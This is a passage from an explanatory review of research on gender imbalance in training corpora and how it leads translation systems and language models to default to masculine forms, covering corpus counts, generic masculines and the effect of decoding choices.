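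The shuffling experiment doesn't show how much of the 77 percent is distortion, because Valentini and colleagues worked with Wikipedia and did not test the Common Crawl embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues used. The distortion may be smaller in Common Crawl, where the pronouns are less lopsided. Measuring it would require shuffling Common Crawl, training new embeddings and calculating what share of the common words still leaned male. Without that test, the 77 percent is weak evidence of male associations, and the steep rise among the most common words is the least trustworthy part.

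The finding about words for people is better supported. Its lists of male and female words are longer and fairly well matched in frequency, and removing the very common pronouns hardly changed the effect. But the test shuffled labels rather than text, so it shows that male and female words differ in how close they are to words for people but can't rule out frequency as part of the reason.

### Male words near occupations

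Counting male and female words near particular words avoids the problem with embeddings. Thaler and colleagues did this in Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection behind the open language model OLMo. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in the same sentences as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85 percent. Healthcare support and cleaning were split almost evenly, while construction and computing were far from even.

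Part of this pattern would appear even if writers linked no occupation with either gender. With 1.8 male words for every female word overall, about 64 percent of the gendered words near such an occupation would be male. An occupation has an even split only if it is linked 1.8 times as closely with female words as with male ones. The even split for healthcare support therefore suggests a fairly strong association with women, which the general surplus of male words offsets.

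Occupations can also lean male in text where male words don't outnumber female ones. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined the 2.1 million sample requests and answers used to instruction-tune OLMo 3, a later model in the same family. Female nouns and pronouns were 7.7 percent more common than male ones. But when the researchers used a language model to label the gender associated with each mention of fifteen occupations, most of the mentions were male. These samples were selected for one stage of training, so they don't contradict the counts from the web. They show that a developer could balance the pronouns in a training text and still leave most of its engineers and programmers male.

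## Is the text that translators learn from skewed too?

In most of the parallel text that researchers have counted, masculine words outnumber feminine ones. The ratio ranges from nearly even to about seven to one, depending on the collection, the language and the words counted.

The ratio of 1.8 for English web pages is only indirect evidence about classic translation systems, which learn from parallel text. Developers collect that text from sources such as parliamentary records, film subtitles, religious texts and web pages that exist in two languages. Only some of it is web text, and people translate some kinds of web page far more often than others.

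The web's ratio of male to female pronouns is more relevant to large language models, which train mostly on untranslated text. The pronoun counts for Llama 2 and PaLM come from the developers' own training text, so for those two models they support the second claim as well as the first. But developers filter web pages before training, so the ratio in GPT-5's undisclosed training text could differ from the web's. Outsiders cannot see Google Translate's parallel text either, so they use counts from the public collections that researchers train on.

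### Masculine and feminine sentences

In *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) examined the training text for five translation systems, which came from WMT and IWSLT, two long-running series of translation competitions. They classed an English sentence as masculine if it had at least one masculine pronoun, no feminine pronoun and no other feminine word from a list of 104 pairs such as "brother" and "sister". Feminine sentences had to meet the same conditions in reverse.

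| English paired with | Sentence pairs | Masculine | Feminine | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.2 million | 4.8% | 0.7% | 7 |
| Russian | 1.6 million | 2.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| French | 35.7 million | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.4 |
| Italian | 161,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Hebrew | 180,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |

This is the best direct evidence for the second claim, because it covers whole training sets rather than samples. More than 90 percent of the sentences are classed as neither masculine nor feminine, but the German set still has roughly 250,000 masculine sentences and 36,000 feminine ones. The ratios are all higher than the web's 1.8, perhaps partly because they count sentences rather than whole pages, which more often contain both "he" and "she".

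A surplus of masculine sentences doesn't necessarily teach a system to guess "he". When a German sentence has "er" and its English translation has "he", the source contains a gender cue, and the system learns to match the two. It would learn to guess from pairs where the foreign sentence leaves the gender open, as with the Turkish "o" or the Spanish "dice". Choubey and colleagues didn't separate out such pairs, and none of their five languages is genderless.

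### The two sides of a Spanish–English pair

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2024), Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues drew two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each of four public collections and ran their counts on both halves of the pairs.

For the English half, they used a fixed list of words such as "he", "him", "his", "himself", "man" and "boy", with the female equivalents. A fixed list doesn't work in Spanish, where most nouns for people have a grammatical gender, as do nouns for objects such as tables and cars. So they had GPT-4 Turbo find every noun and pronoun, mark whether it referred to a person and note its gender. In "El presidente está en la reunión" (the president is in the meeting), "presidente" counts as a masculine word for a person and "reunión" is ignored. On 100 Spanish sentences that people had labelled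 by hand, the model scored about 90 percent on a measure that penalises both missed words and wrong ones.

| Collection | Contents | English, male per female | Spanish, male per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | European Parliament debates | 1.39 and 1.46 | 3.98 and 3.94 |
| CCAligned | Matching pages from Common Crawl | 1.07 and 1.07 | 4.03 and 4.54 |
| Global Voices | News stories translated by volunteers | 1.43 and 1.43 | 4.48 and 4.39 |
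| WMT-News | Texts from the WMT competitions | 3.08 and 3.44 | 6.04 and 5.22 |

CCAligned doesn't fit easily with the explanation from web text. It is the only one of the four from a general web crawl, and its English half is almost balanced. The result is rough, since 1,000 sentences from web pages won't contain many uses of "he" or "she", and the word list includes nouns, which are more balanced than pronouns. Still, if the web's full surplus of "he" carried over into parallel text collected from it, one would expect a ratio higher than 1.07.

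The Spanish half of the same collection has at least four masculine words for every feminine one. Derner and colleagues warn that the Spanish and English figures aren't directly comparable, because the Spanish method catches far more words. A pair that matches "teachers" with "profesores" adds one to the Spanish masculine total and nothing to the English totals. "Profesores" may well include women, so the Spanish figures mix references to men with the generic masculine. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) describes many such forms in Europarl's translations. But a system learning to translate "teachers" is trained on the masculine form whether or not the group includes women. The training text for translation out of English can therefore be heavily masculine even where its English side is nearly balanced.

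Derner and colleagues also sampled Valencian text that developers had gathered to train the language model Aitana. In this sample of official bulletins and parliamentary records, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by between 2.0 and 2.9 to one. This is one of the few noun counts for a language model's non-English training text. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports a masculine skew in MuST-C, a collection of translated TED talks.

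### Who speaks in the European Parliament

Europarl has been a standard training text for translation systems since the 2000s, and the figure people most often cite about it concerns the gender of its speakers. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) matched its sentences with information about the members of parliament who spoke them. Women spoke 32 to 33 percent of the sentences in the ten language pairs used in their experiments. Men had the larger share in every age group except speakers aged 20 to 30, who account for under 1 percent of the English–French text. *Personalized Machine Translation* (2016) sorts sentences by the language in which the member originally spoke and gives similar numbers, with women's share ranging from 31 to 38 percent.

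Women could do half the speaking in a parliament and the speeches could still be mostly about men, because a speaker's gender is separate from the gender of the people being discussed. If a woman says that the commissioner has broken his promise, for example, her sentence adds to women's share of speech and to the count of male pronouns.

The speaker's gender matters when a sentence is about the speaker. A text with two male speakers for every female one will tend to contain more masculine translations of sentences like "I am happy". This effect is limited in Europarl, because its speech is formal and, according to Vanmassenhove and colleagues, few of its sentences use "I". The speaker's gender doesn't directly affect the choice between "he" and "she".

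Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, argues that the 2 to 1 ratio of male to female speakers most likely means more male pronouns and masculine endings as well. The English samples from Derner and colleagues also skew male, but the ratio is smaller, at about 1.4 to 1. Europarl also has few gendered words per sentence. When the developers of *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a Meta system that translates speech and text, searched several English collections for a list of pronouns and nouns such as "he" and "mother", Europarl was among those with extremely few matches.

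### Nouns for people in 55 languages

The broadest survey is by Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, who work at Meta. They wanted a count that anyone could repeat in many languages, which meant keeping the list of words short. The method has four steps:

1. Start from about 30 English nouns, each in the singular and plural, and sort them into masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified ("person", "parent").
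2. Have native speakers translate the list into the other languages, adding case endings and other forms, and move each word to the class where it belongs. A word can be in two classes. The Spanish "abuelos" means both "grandfathers" and "grandparents", so it is masculine and unspecified.
3. Split a text into words and add one to a class whenever a word matches an entry in it.
4. Divide each total by the number of words in the text.

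"My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine total, for "mother". "Nurse" isn't counted because the list has no occupations. The list also has no pronouns, so the study doesn't measure whether "he" outnumbers "she" in any language.

Muller and colleagues applied this to three sets of text. FLORES contains sentences based on Wikipedia and NTREX contains sentences from the news, both translated from English into many languages. The third set was a sample of Common Crawl with 100,000 documents per language. They present the results as a description of translation data, but FLORES and NTREX are test sets, which researchers use to score finished systems. The Common Crawl sample is raw web text without translations, so it resembles the training data of language models rather than that of classic translation systems.

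The table gives masculine and feminine matches as a percentage of all words. The averages cover every language the researchers counted in that set.

| Language | FLORES: masc. / fem. | NTREX: masc. / fem. | Common Crawl: masc. / fem. |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.065 / 0.121 | 0.203 / 0.166 | 0.115 / 0.120 |
| German | 0.059 / 0.114 | 0.192 / 0.162 | 0.099 / 0.144 |
| Spanish | 0.201 / 0.104 | 0.297 / 0.162 | 0.255 / 0.122 |
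| Belarusian | 0.434 / 0.161 | 0.574 / 0.224 | 0.447 / 0.122 |
| Average | 0.144 / 0.128 | 0.224 / 0.180 | 0.260 / 0.212 |

In the Spanish sample from Common Crawl, 0.255 percent of the 3,046,193 words matched the masculine list and 0.122 percent matched the feminine one. That is about 7,800 masculine matches and 3,700 feminine, or 2.1 to one. The ratio is 1.8 in the news sentences and 1.9 in the ones based on Wikipedia, so it hardly depends on the subject matter.

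Some of those 7,800 words don't refer to men. "Padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents", and a program that looks at one word at a time can't distinguish the two meanings. In other cases the translator added a gender. NTREX contains an English headline about a shark injuring a "13-year-old", who becomes "un niño", a boy, in the Spanish. The rest of the article may have made clear that the child was a boy, but a system trained only on the two headlines would still learn to add a gender where the English gives only an age.

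In 16 languages, including Spanish, French, Italian, Catalan and Indonesian, masculine nouns outnumber feminine nouns in all three sets. Results for the other languages are mixed. Lithuanian leans masculine in the news and feminine in Common Crawl, while Danish is nearly even in the news and clearly feminine in Common Crawl. Muller and colleagues emphasize that the average is masculine in every set. But in Common Crawl, by far the largest set, masculine nouns lead in 24 of the 48 languages and feminine nouns lead in the other 24, including Turkish, Finnish, German and, narrowly, English.

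The two test sets are too small to be strong evidence. English FLORES has about 15 masculine matches and 28 feminine ones. Muller and colleagues name Arabic among the 30 languages that lean masculine in NTREX, but its percentages amount to roughly 55 masculine words and 54 feminine ones. Spelling coincidences also affect a few results. The Vietnamese word "ba" means both "father" and "three", which inflates the masculine count.

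Male nouns such as "man" outnumber female nouns such as "mother" in the web text of some languages, but not across languages in general. This fits the English evidence, where the imbalance is much stronger in pronouns than in nouns. It doesn't show whether words for occupations are balanced, such as the German "Arzt" (male doctor) and "Ärztin" (female doctor). Fathers and mothers could appear equally often in a language's web text even if nearly all doctors appear in the masculine.

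### Text that machines have written

Training text increasingly includes machine translations. Developers sometimes train one system on another's translations, and crawled web pages contain unlabelled machine translations. If those translations lean masculine, they add to the skew, as Zou and Schiebinger argued.

Machine translation into Italian does favor the masculine. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) put a list of English words through Google Translate. Of the 157 that had no gender in English, 91 came back masculine and 32 feminine. Single words are a harsh test, because the masculine is also the form an Italian dictionary would list first. Vanmassenhove describes an experiment with whole texts, in which she and her colleagues trained translation systems and then had them translate the text they had been trained on. The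 most common French form of "président", the masculine singular, became even more common in the output. The rarest, the feminine plural "présidentes", became rarer and disappeared entirely from the output of some systems.

The gender balance is less uniform in stories written by language models. Derner and colleagues had three small open models, two versions of Llama 3 and one of Qwen 2.5, continue short prompts in English, Spanish and Valencian. Although the prompts were balanced for common stereotypes, all three models produced more male references than female ones. But Derner and Batistič compared a range of models in *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* and found that the balance varied widely, with some models close to equal numbers. Training on model-written text may therefore introduce a male skew or reduce an existing one, depending on which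 model wrote the text.

The evidence that male words outnumber female ones is strongest for English pronouns in the WMT and IWSLT training sets and in the training text of Llama 2 and PaLM. It is equally strong for Spanish words for people, which skewed male in all four collections that Derner and colleagues sampled. A male surplus is doubtful in the English side of web-crawled parallel text. None of these studies counted how often human translators render a genderless pronoun as "he" or "she", which is the count that matters most for "o bir doktor".

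## Masculine forms that do not refer to men

Derner and colleagues counted far more masculine than feminine words in their Spanish samples, but some of the masculine words were probably generic, meaning that they didn't refer specifically to men. Where writers often use generic masculines, a text can contain many masculine words even if it discusses women as much as men. A translation system that uses the masculine may then be copying a rule of grammar.

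### One form with two readings

In *Zeugen gesucht!*, the linguists Trutkowski and Weiß define a generic noun or pronoun as one that can specify a person's gender but doesn't in the sentence at hand. The German "Linguist" can be generic because it can mean either a male linguist or a linguist of any gender. "Bruder" (brother) can't, because it always means a male. Neither can "Mensch" (human being), which is grammatically masculine but has no separate male meaning.

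In Spanish, "los profesores" can mean a group of male teachers or a mixed group, while "las profesoras" means only women. By the traditional rule, one man among a hundred teachers is enough for the masculine. If half of all teachers are women and groups of five form at random, only 1 group in 32 will consist entirely of women. The other 31 will take the masculine, so a program that counts words will find 31 masculine plurals for every feminine one.

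The German sentence "der Arzt kommt um acht" (the doctor is coming at eight) is harder to classify. The writer may know that the doctor is a man or may not know who is on duty. The sentence is the same in both cases, and it adds one masculine noun to the count.

English pronouns used to work in a similar way. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* gives the example "Every student should hand in his master's thesis on time", where "his" covers students of any gender, though a count of male pronouns would still include it.

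Some real examples are less clear-cut. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024) studied German press texts in *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*. They found the masculine plural "die Psychologen" before the names of a woman and a man, Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman. One magazine described one woman with three feminine nouns and a masculine one, "Kinderkutschierer" (children's coachman). A report on "sieben Umweltaktivisten" (seven environmental activists) did not give anyone's gender. The researchers treated such cases as generic, although all seven activists could have been men.

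### How many masculine nouns are generic

Müller-Spitzer and colleagues had two research assistants read 261 whole texts from 2006 to 2020, because software at the time could not reliably separate the two readings. The texts came from the news agency DPA and three magazines. The assistants agreed on 3,196 nouns for people, and the five kinds below cover 93 percent of them.

| Kind of noun | Example | Share |
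|---|---|---|
| One form for any gender | Person, Mensch | 27% |
| Masculine, generic | Wissenschaftler, for scientists in general | 25% |
| Masculine, for a particular man or men | Wissenschaftler, for male scientists | 23% |
| Gender is part of the word's meaning | Tante (aunt), Onkel (uncle) | 10% |
| Feminine form with an added ending | Ärztin | 8% |

Counting all masculine forms against feminine ones with an added ending would give a ratio of about 6 to 1. Without the generic masculines, the ratio is 2.9 to 1. Grammar therefore accounts for roughly half of the masculine forms in this comparison, but the rest still clearly outnumber the feminine forms.

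That surplus comes mostly from the news agency. Where the context revealed a person's gender, 80 percent of the agency's references were to men and 19 percent to women, while the magazines referred to women slightly more often than to men (53 percent to 45 percent). Yet generic masculines were even more common in the magazines than in the agency reports. They made up at least a quarter of the magazines' nouns for people, while masculine nouns for particular men made up less than a tenth.

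These proportions can't simply be applied to the web or to Spanish. They come from edited German journalism, and one of the magazines, *Brigitte*, is largely responsible for the high share of women. They also depend on the noun. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, examined 6,195 uses of 21 German nouns and found considerable differences, especially between roles anyone can have, such as "citizen", and positions of prestige, such as "minister". A single correction factor for masculine counts would therefore be unreliable.

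### Do readers think of men?

Critics of the generic masculine object that readers often take it to mean men, whatever the writer intended. In the best-known experiment, reported in 2008 in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "The spies came out of the meeting room", followed by one that mentioned some of the women or some of the men in the group. They asked whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation. English speakers followed stereotypes, expecting beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, favoured men even for beauticians. Since the English nouns had no gender, this suggests that grammar caused the difference.

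Another experiment asked people to name three sportspeople, three singers, three politicians and three television presenters. Worldcrunch's *A cold German takedown of gender inclusive language*, an article critical of such language, gives the average number of women among the twelve names:

- 2.4 when the question used the generic masculine
- 2.7 when it used both the masculine and the feminine form
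- 4.7 when it used a form with an asterisk before the feminine ending, as in "Politiker*innen"

The article calls these effects modest at most, which is fair for the first comparison. Mentioning women explicitly added only 0.3 of a name, so much of the preference for men may reflect who is famous. "Modest" is a less fair description of the asterisk's effect, which nearly doubled the number of women named. But the asterisk form closely resembles the feminine plural, so it may have pushed people toward women rather than only removing a push toward men.

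The evidence is mixed. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* cites two studies that found no male bias. *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* (2024) reports that the masculine made readers think more of men, but that a feminine form meant to cover everyone biased them more strongly toward women. German readers seem to apply the masculine to women more easily than the feminine to men.

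Trutkowski and Weiß defend the convention by separating what a word means from what people associate with it. In one experiment, German speakers described bridges as elegant and slender, while Spanish speakers described them as big and strong. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, but neither elegance nor strength is part of its meaning. They argue that a reader can similarly picture men when reading "Piloten" even though the word can also refer to women.

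Trutkowski and Weiß support this with a grammatical test. German speakers accept "Hans ist Pilot. Maria auch." (Hans is a pilot. So is Maria.), where the masculine noun also applies to a woman. They reject "Maria ist Pilotin. Hans auch.", where the feminine noun would have to apply to a man. Trutkowski and Weiß also trace generic masculines back to Old High German, using words such as "guest", "neighbour" and "sinner". Women could always be guests or sinners, so the generic reading can't have begun only when women entered male professions.

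However, "Anna ist ein netter Lehrer" (Anna is a nice teacher, with the masculine noun) sounds odd to many Germans, whereas "Anna ist ein netter Mensch" (Anna is a nice person) does not. Trutkowski and Weiß conclude that the male meaning of "Lehrer" is the basic one and that the generic meaning derives from it, which concedes a point to the critics. If they are right, it would be unsurprising for readers to think of men first.

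Some defenders also object that the experiments test unusual sentences. They consider the generic masculine most typical in indefinite phrases, such as "the situation of foreigners in Germany", whereas "the spies" is definite. The 2025 count partly supports this view, because most generic masculines were plural and indefinite. But Müller-Spitzer and colleagues cite a newer experiment that added words such as "all" and still found a male bias.

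This dispute is more about the effects of a masculine translation than its origin. A translator can write "profesores" out of convention, and a reader can still picture men. The objection weakens the idea that a conventional masculine is harmless.

### Do language models continue the convention?

*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, EMNLP 2026) measured how often language models use generic masculines in French, in ordinary answers to questions rather than in translations. The six models, all small or fairly old by late 2026, were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3.

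The prompts came from four existing collections of French questions and instructions. The researchers removed those that referred to particular people, then ran two experiments. The first used 10,000 prompts with no generic masculine, such as a question about why some medicines cause weight gain. The second used 4,556 prompts that contained one, such as a question about how to become a lifeguard ("sauveteur").

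To find masculine nouns in the answers, the researchers built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people. They used GPT-4o mini to check whether each noun referred to a person in context, since a word like "facteur" can mean a postman or a factor. Its classifications agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers measured the share of answers with a generic masculine. They also divided the numbers of generic masculines, neutral nouns and inclusive forms by the number of nouns for people.

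| Measure | Prompts without a generic masculine | Prompts with one |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain a generic masculine, average | 28% | 79% |
| Generic masculines per 100 nouns for people | 54–59 | 77–80 |
| Neutral nouns, such as "personne", per 100 | 15–18 | 5–9 |
| Inclusive forms, such as "il ou elle", per 100 | under 1 | under 1 |

The 28 percent looks low mainly because many answers don't mention people. Among those that do, 69 to 76 percent contained a generic masculine. Repetition partly explains the jump to 79 percent, since an answer about becoming a "sauveteur" will probably use the word again.

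The most useful comparison is with answers written by people, 23 percent of which contained a generic masculine in one collection and 31 percent in the other. The models fell between the two. Both groups of people used more generic masculines per noun than any of the models, at 61 and 65 per 100 nouns. The models therefore continue the convention, but there is no sign in these results that they exaggerate it. The comparison is rough because there were only two human collections, one of them from French Wikipedia users.

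Doyen and Todirascu count every generic masculine as bias, which defenders of the convention would dispute. Their filters may also have let through some words that refer specifically to men. For example, "homme" (man) is among the fifteen most common "generic" nouns in the first experiment. It can mean humankind, but it usually means a male.

A model can use the masculine for everyone in its own writing and still interpret it in a prompt as meaning men. In *L’écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue*, Ducel, Sato and colleagues had five small open models name famous people in 49 roles, such as authors and singers. They varied only the verb and the form of the role noun across 44,100 French texts. Masculine prompts produced the highest proportion of men, whether the role was stereotypically male, female or neutral. Inclusive prompts, which named both genders, produced a lower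 proportion, and feminine prompts produced the lowest. Masculine and inclusive prompts should have given similar results if the models had treated the masculine as fully generic.

### Where the convention can explain the masculine

The convention fits translation into Spanish or German well, especially for groups. When a system translates "the teachers" as "los profesores", it follows the traditional rule, as Europarl's human translators often did. The annotators for *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* marked more than 600 different words in each language that a gender-neutral version would have to change, and most of those marked where the English left gender open were generic masculines. Training on text that mentions equal numbers of men and women would not remove this pattern, because mixed groups would still take the masculine.

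The generic masculine is a weaker explanation when a sentence is about one unknown doctor. "Der Arzt" is acceptable there, but generic masculines are mostly plural, while many translation tests use sentences about a single person. The convention may also help explain why Murillo and colleagues found more masculine job nouns in translations from Basque than employment statistics would predict, since those statistics don't reflect the use of masculine nouns for people who aren't known to be men.

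The generic masculine rule doesn't explain two kinds of output. One is a masculine noun for a known woman, as when ChatGPT used "il contadino" for a farmer whom the English text called "she". The other is a feminine noun for a nurse of unknown gender. A system that followed the rule in Spanish would use the masculine "enfermero" for that nurse. In German, the masculine is a less obvious default because "Krankenschwester" (female nurse) and "Krankenpfleger" (male nurse) are separate words.

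The convention explains much less about translation into present-day English. Doyen and Todirascu describe generic "he" as old-fashioned, and writers can now use "they". Even in older English, generic "he" normally referred back to a phrase such as "every student" or "the reader". "He is a doctor" has no such phrase before it, so readers would have taken it to be about a man. Google Translate was not following an English rule, then, when it translated "o bir doktor" as "He is a doctor".

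Generic pronouns could still have an indirect effect by adding "he"s to training text. Some of these may come from other languages. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* quotes a Dutch headline about what a student costs and what "hij" (he) generates, where "hij" refers to a student of any gender. A literal English translation keeps the "he", and a system trained on the pair learns from it. The size of this effect is unknown because the English pronoun counts don't separate generic "he" from "he" that refers to a man.

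English models also favor men when the text contains no generic masculine. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) gave models sentences about groups such as "the athletes" and measured how probable "men", "women" and "people" were in the next sentence. After neutral nouns, Qwen2.5, the largest model they tested, assigned "men" about three times the probability of "women". The English nouns have no masculine gender, so their grammar can't explain the gap. Some of them, such as "fencer", may carry male stereotypes, which could explain part of it.

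## How an imbalance in text becomes a fixed choice of "he"

When Qwen2.5 gives "men" three times the probability of "women", "women" still has a chance of appearing, but a translation of "o bir doktor" contains only one pronoun. Suppose a system gives "he" a probability of 60 percent and "she" 40 percent. If the system always picks the more likely word, everyone who enters the sentence will get "he".

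### From 60 percent to every time

Training alone doesn't produce this jump. Suppose that human translators wrote "he" in 60 percent of the training pairs with such a sentence and "she" in the rest, and that nothing in the source tells the two groups apart. Training raises the logarithm of the probability of the human translators' words, which for these pairs averages

0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p)

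where p is the probability of "he". This is highest when p is 0.6. A larger p would gain a little on the pairs with "he" and lose more on the pairs with "she". In theory, then, training copies the imbalance in the text, and decoding turns 60 percent into 100.

Developers decode this way because the output matches human translations more often. If human translators use "he" 60 percent of the time, a system that always writes "he" will match them 60 percent of the time. A system that samples, picking each pronoun at random in proportion to its probability, will match them only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, found that switching a fully trained system from sampling to a search for the likeliest translation raised its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 14 points.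 This very large gain applies to all words, not only pronouns.

Even an ideal translator misrepresents some workers if it always uses the same pronoun for an occupation that includes both men and women. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, consider an occupation in which 60 percent of the workers are women. The best single choice is "she", which leaves out the 40 percent who are men, while "he" leaves out 60 percent. Farkas and Németh count only the extra 20 points as bias, and divide them by the unavoidable 40 to get a score of 0.5. Balanced training text wouldn't remove the unavoidable 40 points because, as Vanmassenhove points out, it wouldn't make a system offer more than one translation.

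A translation system gives the same sentence the same pronoun each time, but it may give the same occupation a different pronoun in a slightly different sentence. Farkas and Németh found that capitalising the first letter of a Hungarian sentence or leaving out the optional article "egy" could change Google Translate's pronoun. If such a small change can flip the pronoun, the probabilities of "he" and "she" were probably close to begin with.

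Roberts and colleagues tested how decoding affects pronouns in translations from German into English. They compared sampling with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step and returns the best complete one. Sampling reproduced 35 percent of the "she"s in the human translations, and beam search only 4 percent. For "her" the figures were 33 and 2 percent. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

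These figures exaggerate the effect of decoding. To compare translations of equal quality, the researchers stopped training the beam-search system after a third of one pass through the data but trained the sampling system to the end. A system trained so briefly may fail to distinguish "er" (he) from "sie" (she), whether it uses beam search or sampling.

A second comparison, with fully trained systems, is fairer. The researchers lowered the temperature, which makes sampling favour likely words more strongly. As the temperature fell, the female share of the pronouns fell in translations into English from both German and French, but rose in translations from English into German. Search favours the more common word, whatever its gender, and "sie" is more common in German text than "er" because it also means "they" and, with a capital letter, "you".

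The temperature matters for language models too, because chat services often sample their answers. With "he" at 60 percent, the chance of getting "he" is

0.6^(1/T) ÷ [0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T)]

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 this is 60 percent, at 0.5 it is 69 percent, at 0.2 it is 88 percent, and near 0 it is practically 100. The same model could therefore have a mild default in one product and an absolute one in another.

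### When a general skew flips an occupation

A general surplus of "he" can make "he" the more likely word for a particular occupation, depending on how many of the workers are women and how often people write about those women.

Let f be the female share of an occupation, meaning the proportion of its workers who are women. Suppose that writers mention each man in the job k times as often as each woman. Mentions of men are then proportional to k × (1 − f) and mentions of women to f, so "he" is likelier when

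k × (1 − f) > f, or f < k ÷ (k + 1)

The table gives this threshold for several values of k, together with the balance of pronouns for a job in which 88 percent of the workers are women.

| Mentions per man for each mention per woman (k) | "He" is likelier below a female share of | Pronouns for a job that is 88% female |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.3 "she" per "he" |
| 1.8 | 64% | 4.1 "she" per "he" |
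| 2 | 67% | 3.7 "she" per "he" |
| 4 | 80% | 1.8 "she" per "he" |
| 8 | 89% | 1.1 "he" per "she" |

At k = 2, for example, each man is mentioned twice as often as each woman, so 12 men get 24 mentions for every 88 that the women get. "She" is still about 3.7 times as common as "he" in the text, and a system that picks the more likely word should write "she" every time. The choice changes to "he" only when k exceeds 88 ÷ 12, or about 7.3.

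A general skew of the size found in web text can therefore account for "he" in many occupations with a female majority, but not in those where nearly all the workers are women. For occupations above the threshold, decoding removes the "he"s, just as it removes the "she"s for those below it. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports an English example in which language models completed sentences instead of translating. For occupations held mostly by women, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in over 45 percent of completions and "he" in under 4 percent. That ratio of at least 11 to 1 is more lopsided than the ratio in the text would be for a job that is 88 percent female at k = 2.

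### Where the threshold could fail

The calculation assumes that k is the same for every occupation. Figures from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), make this doubtful. They compared US employment statistics for 60 occupations with a list of how often each noun refers to a man or a woman in a large collection of web news. The two were correlated at 0.67, but women's share was systematically lower in the news. For example, women made up 38.5 percent of managers but only 5.18 percent of the mentions of managers.

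From these two percentages one can work out k for managers:

k = (94.82 ÷ 5.18) ÷ (61.5 ÷ 38.5) ≈ 11

With a k of 11, the threshold is 92 percent, so even a job that is 88 percent female would get "he". The clearest way male-heavy text could produce "he" for occupations held mostly by women is if writers mention the women in those jobs far less than the overall ratio suggests. But managers are mostly men, and their k may be a poor guide to the k for nurses or secretaries. The news list is also imperfect because a program inferred the gender of each mention, and it is about a decade older than the employment figures.

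Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, found another sign that writers treat occupations differently. If markedness explains phrases such as "female doctor", "female" should be most common before jobs that men dominate, and "male" before jobs that women dominate. The researchers looked for both adjectives before 37 occupation nouns in 119 billion words of Reddit discussions and 3 billion words of Wikipedia, and found little support for this. On Reddit, writers used both "female" and "male" more often when more of the workers were women, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.42. This makes a constant k less plausible, although the evidence is about adjectives rather than pronouns and, since both adjectives rise together, doesn't show whether k goes up or down.

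The other assumptions are hard to test. One is that pronouns near an occupation refer to the worker, but in "the nurse helped him", "him" refers to a patient. Another is that the employment statistics describe the same country and period as the text. The third is that the system learns a separate balance of "he" and "she" for each occupation, which is harder for jobs that rarely appear in its training text. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a speech translator often produced the gendered form that was rarer for that word in its training text, so counts for each word don't determine the choice on their own.

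Three of Farkas and Németh's examples allow a small test of the threshold. In April 2020, Google Translate used "he" for a statistician, although 73 percent of Hungarian statisticians were women, which requires a k of more than 2.7. It used "she" for a dancer and "he" for a choreographer, although the Hungarian census counts both in one category that is 58 percent female. "She" for the dancer requires a k of less than 1.4, so no single value fits both the statistician and the dancer.

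This means that the overall ratio and the employment figures aren't enough to predict the pronoun. One also needs the gender balance for each occupation in the training text. The explanation from web text could still be right. The census combines dancers and choreographers, whose gender balances may differ greatly, and Farkas and Németh think that Google's early training text was probably mostly written in English, so the Hungarian workforce may be the wrong comparison.

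### Comparing the training text with the output

Amplification means that an imbalance is larger in a system's output than in its training text, so researchers need the training text to measure it. *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation* (Ondoño-Soler and Forcada, 2022) examines OPUS-MT, an open neural system whose developers released the 154 million sentence pairs they trained it on.

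The experiment worked as follows:

1. They looked for common English occupation nouns in the training text and matched each with a Spanish noun that has separate masculine and feminine forms. After removing ambiguous cases they had 88 pairs, such as "nurse" with "enfermera" and "enfermero".
2. For each pair they took between 300 and 1,000 sentences from the training text and counted the masculine and feminine forms in the Spanish translations.
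3. They ran the English half of the same sentences through OPUS-MT and counted again.

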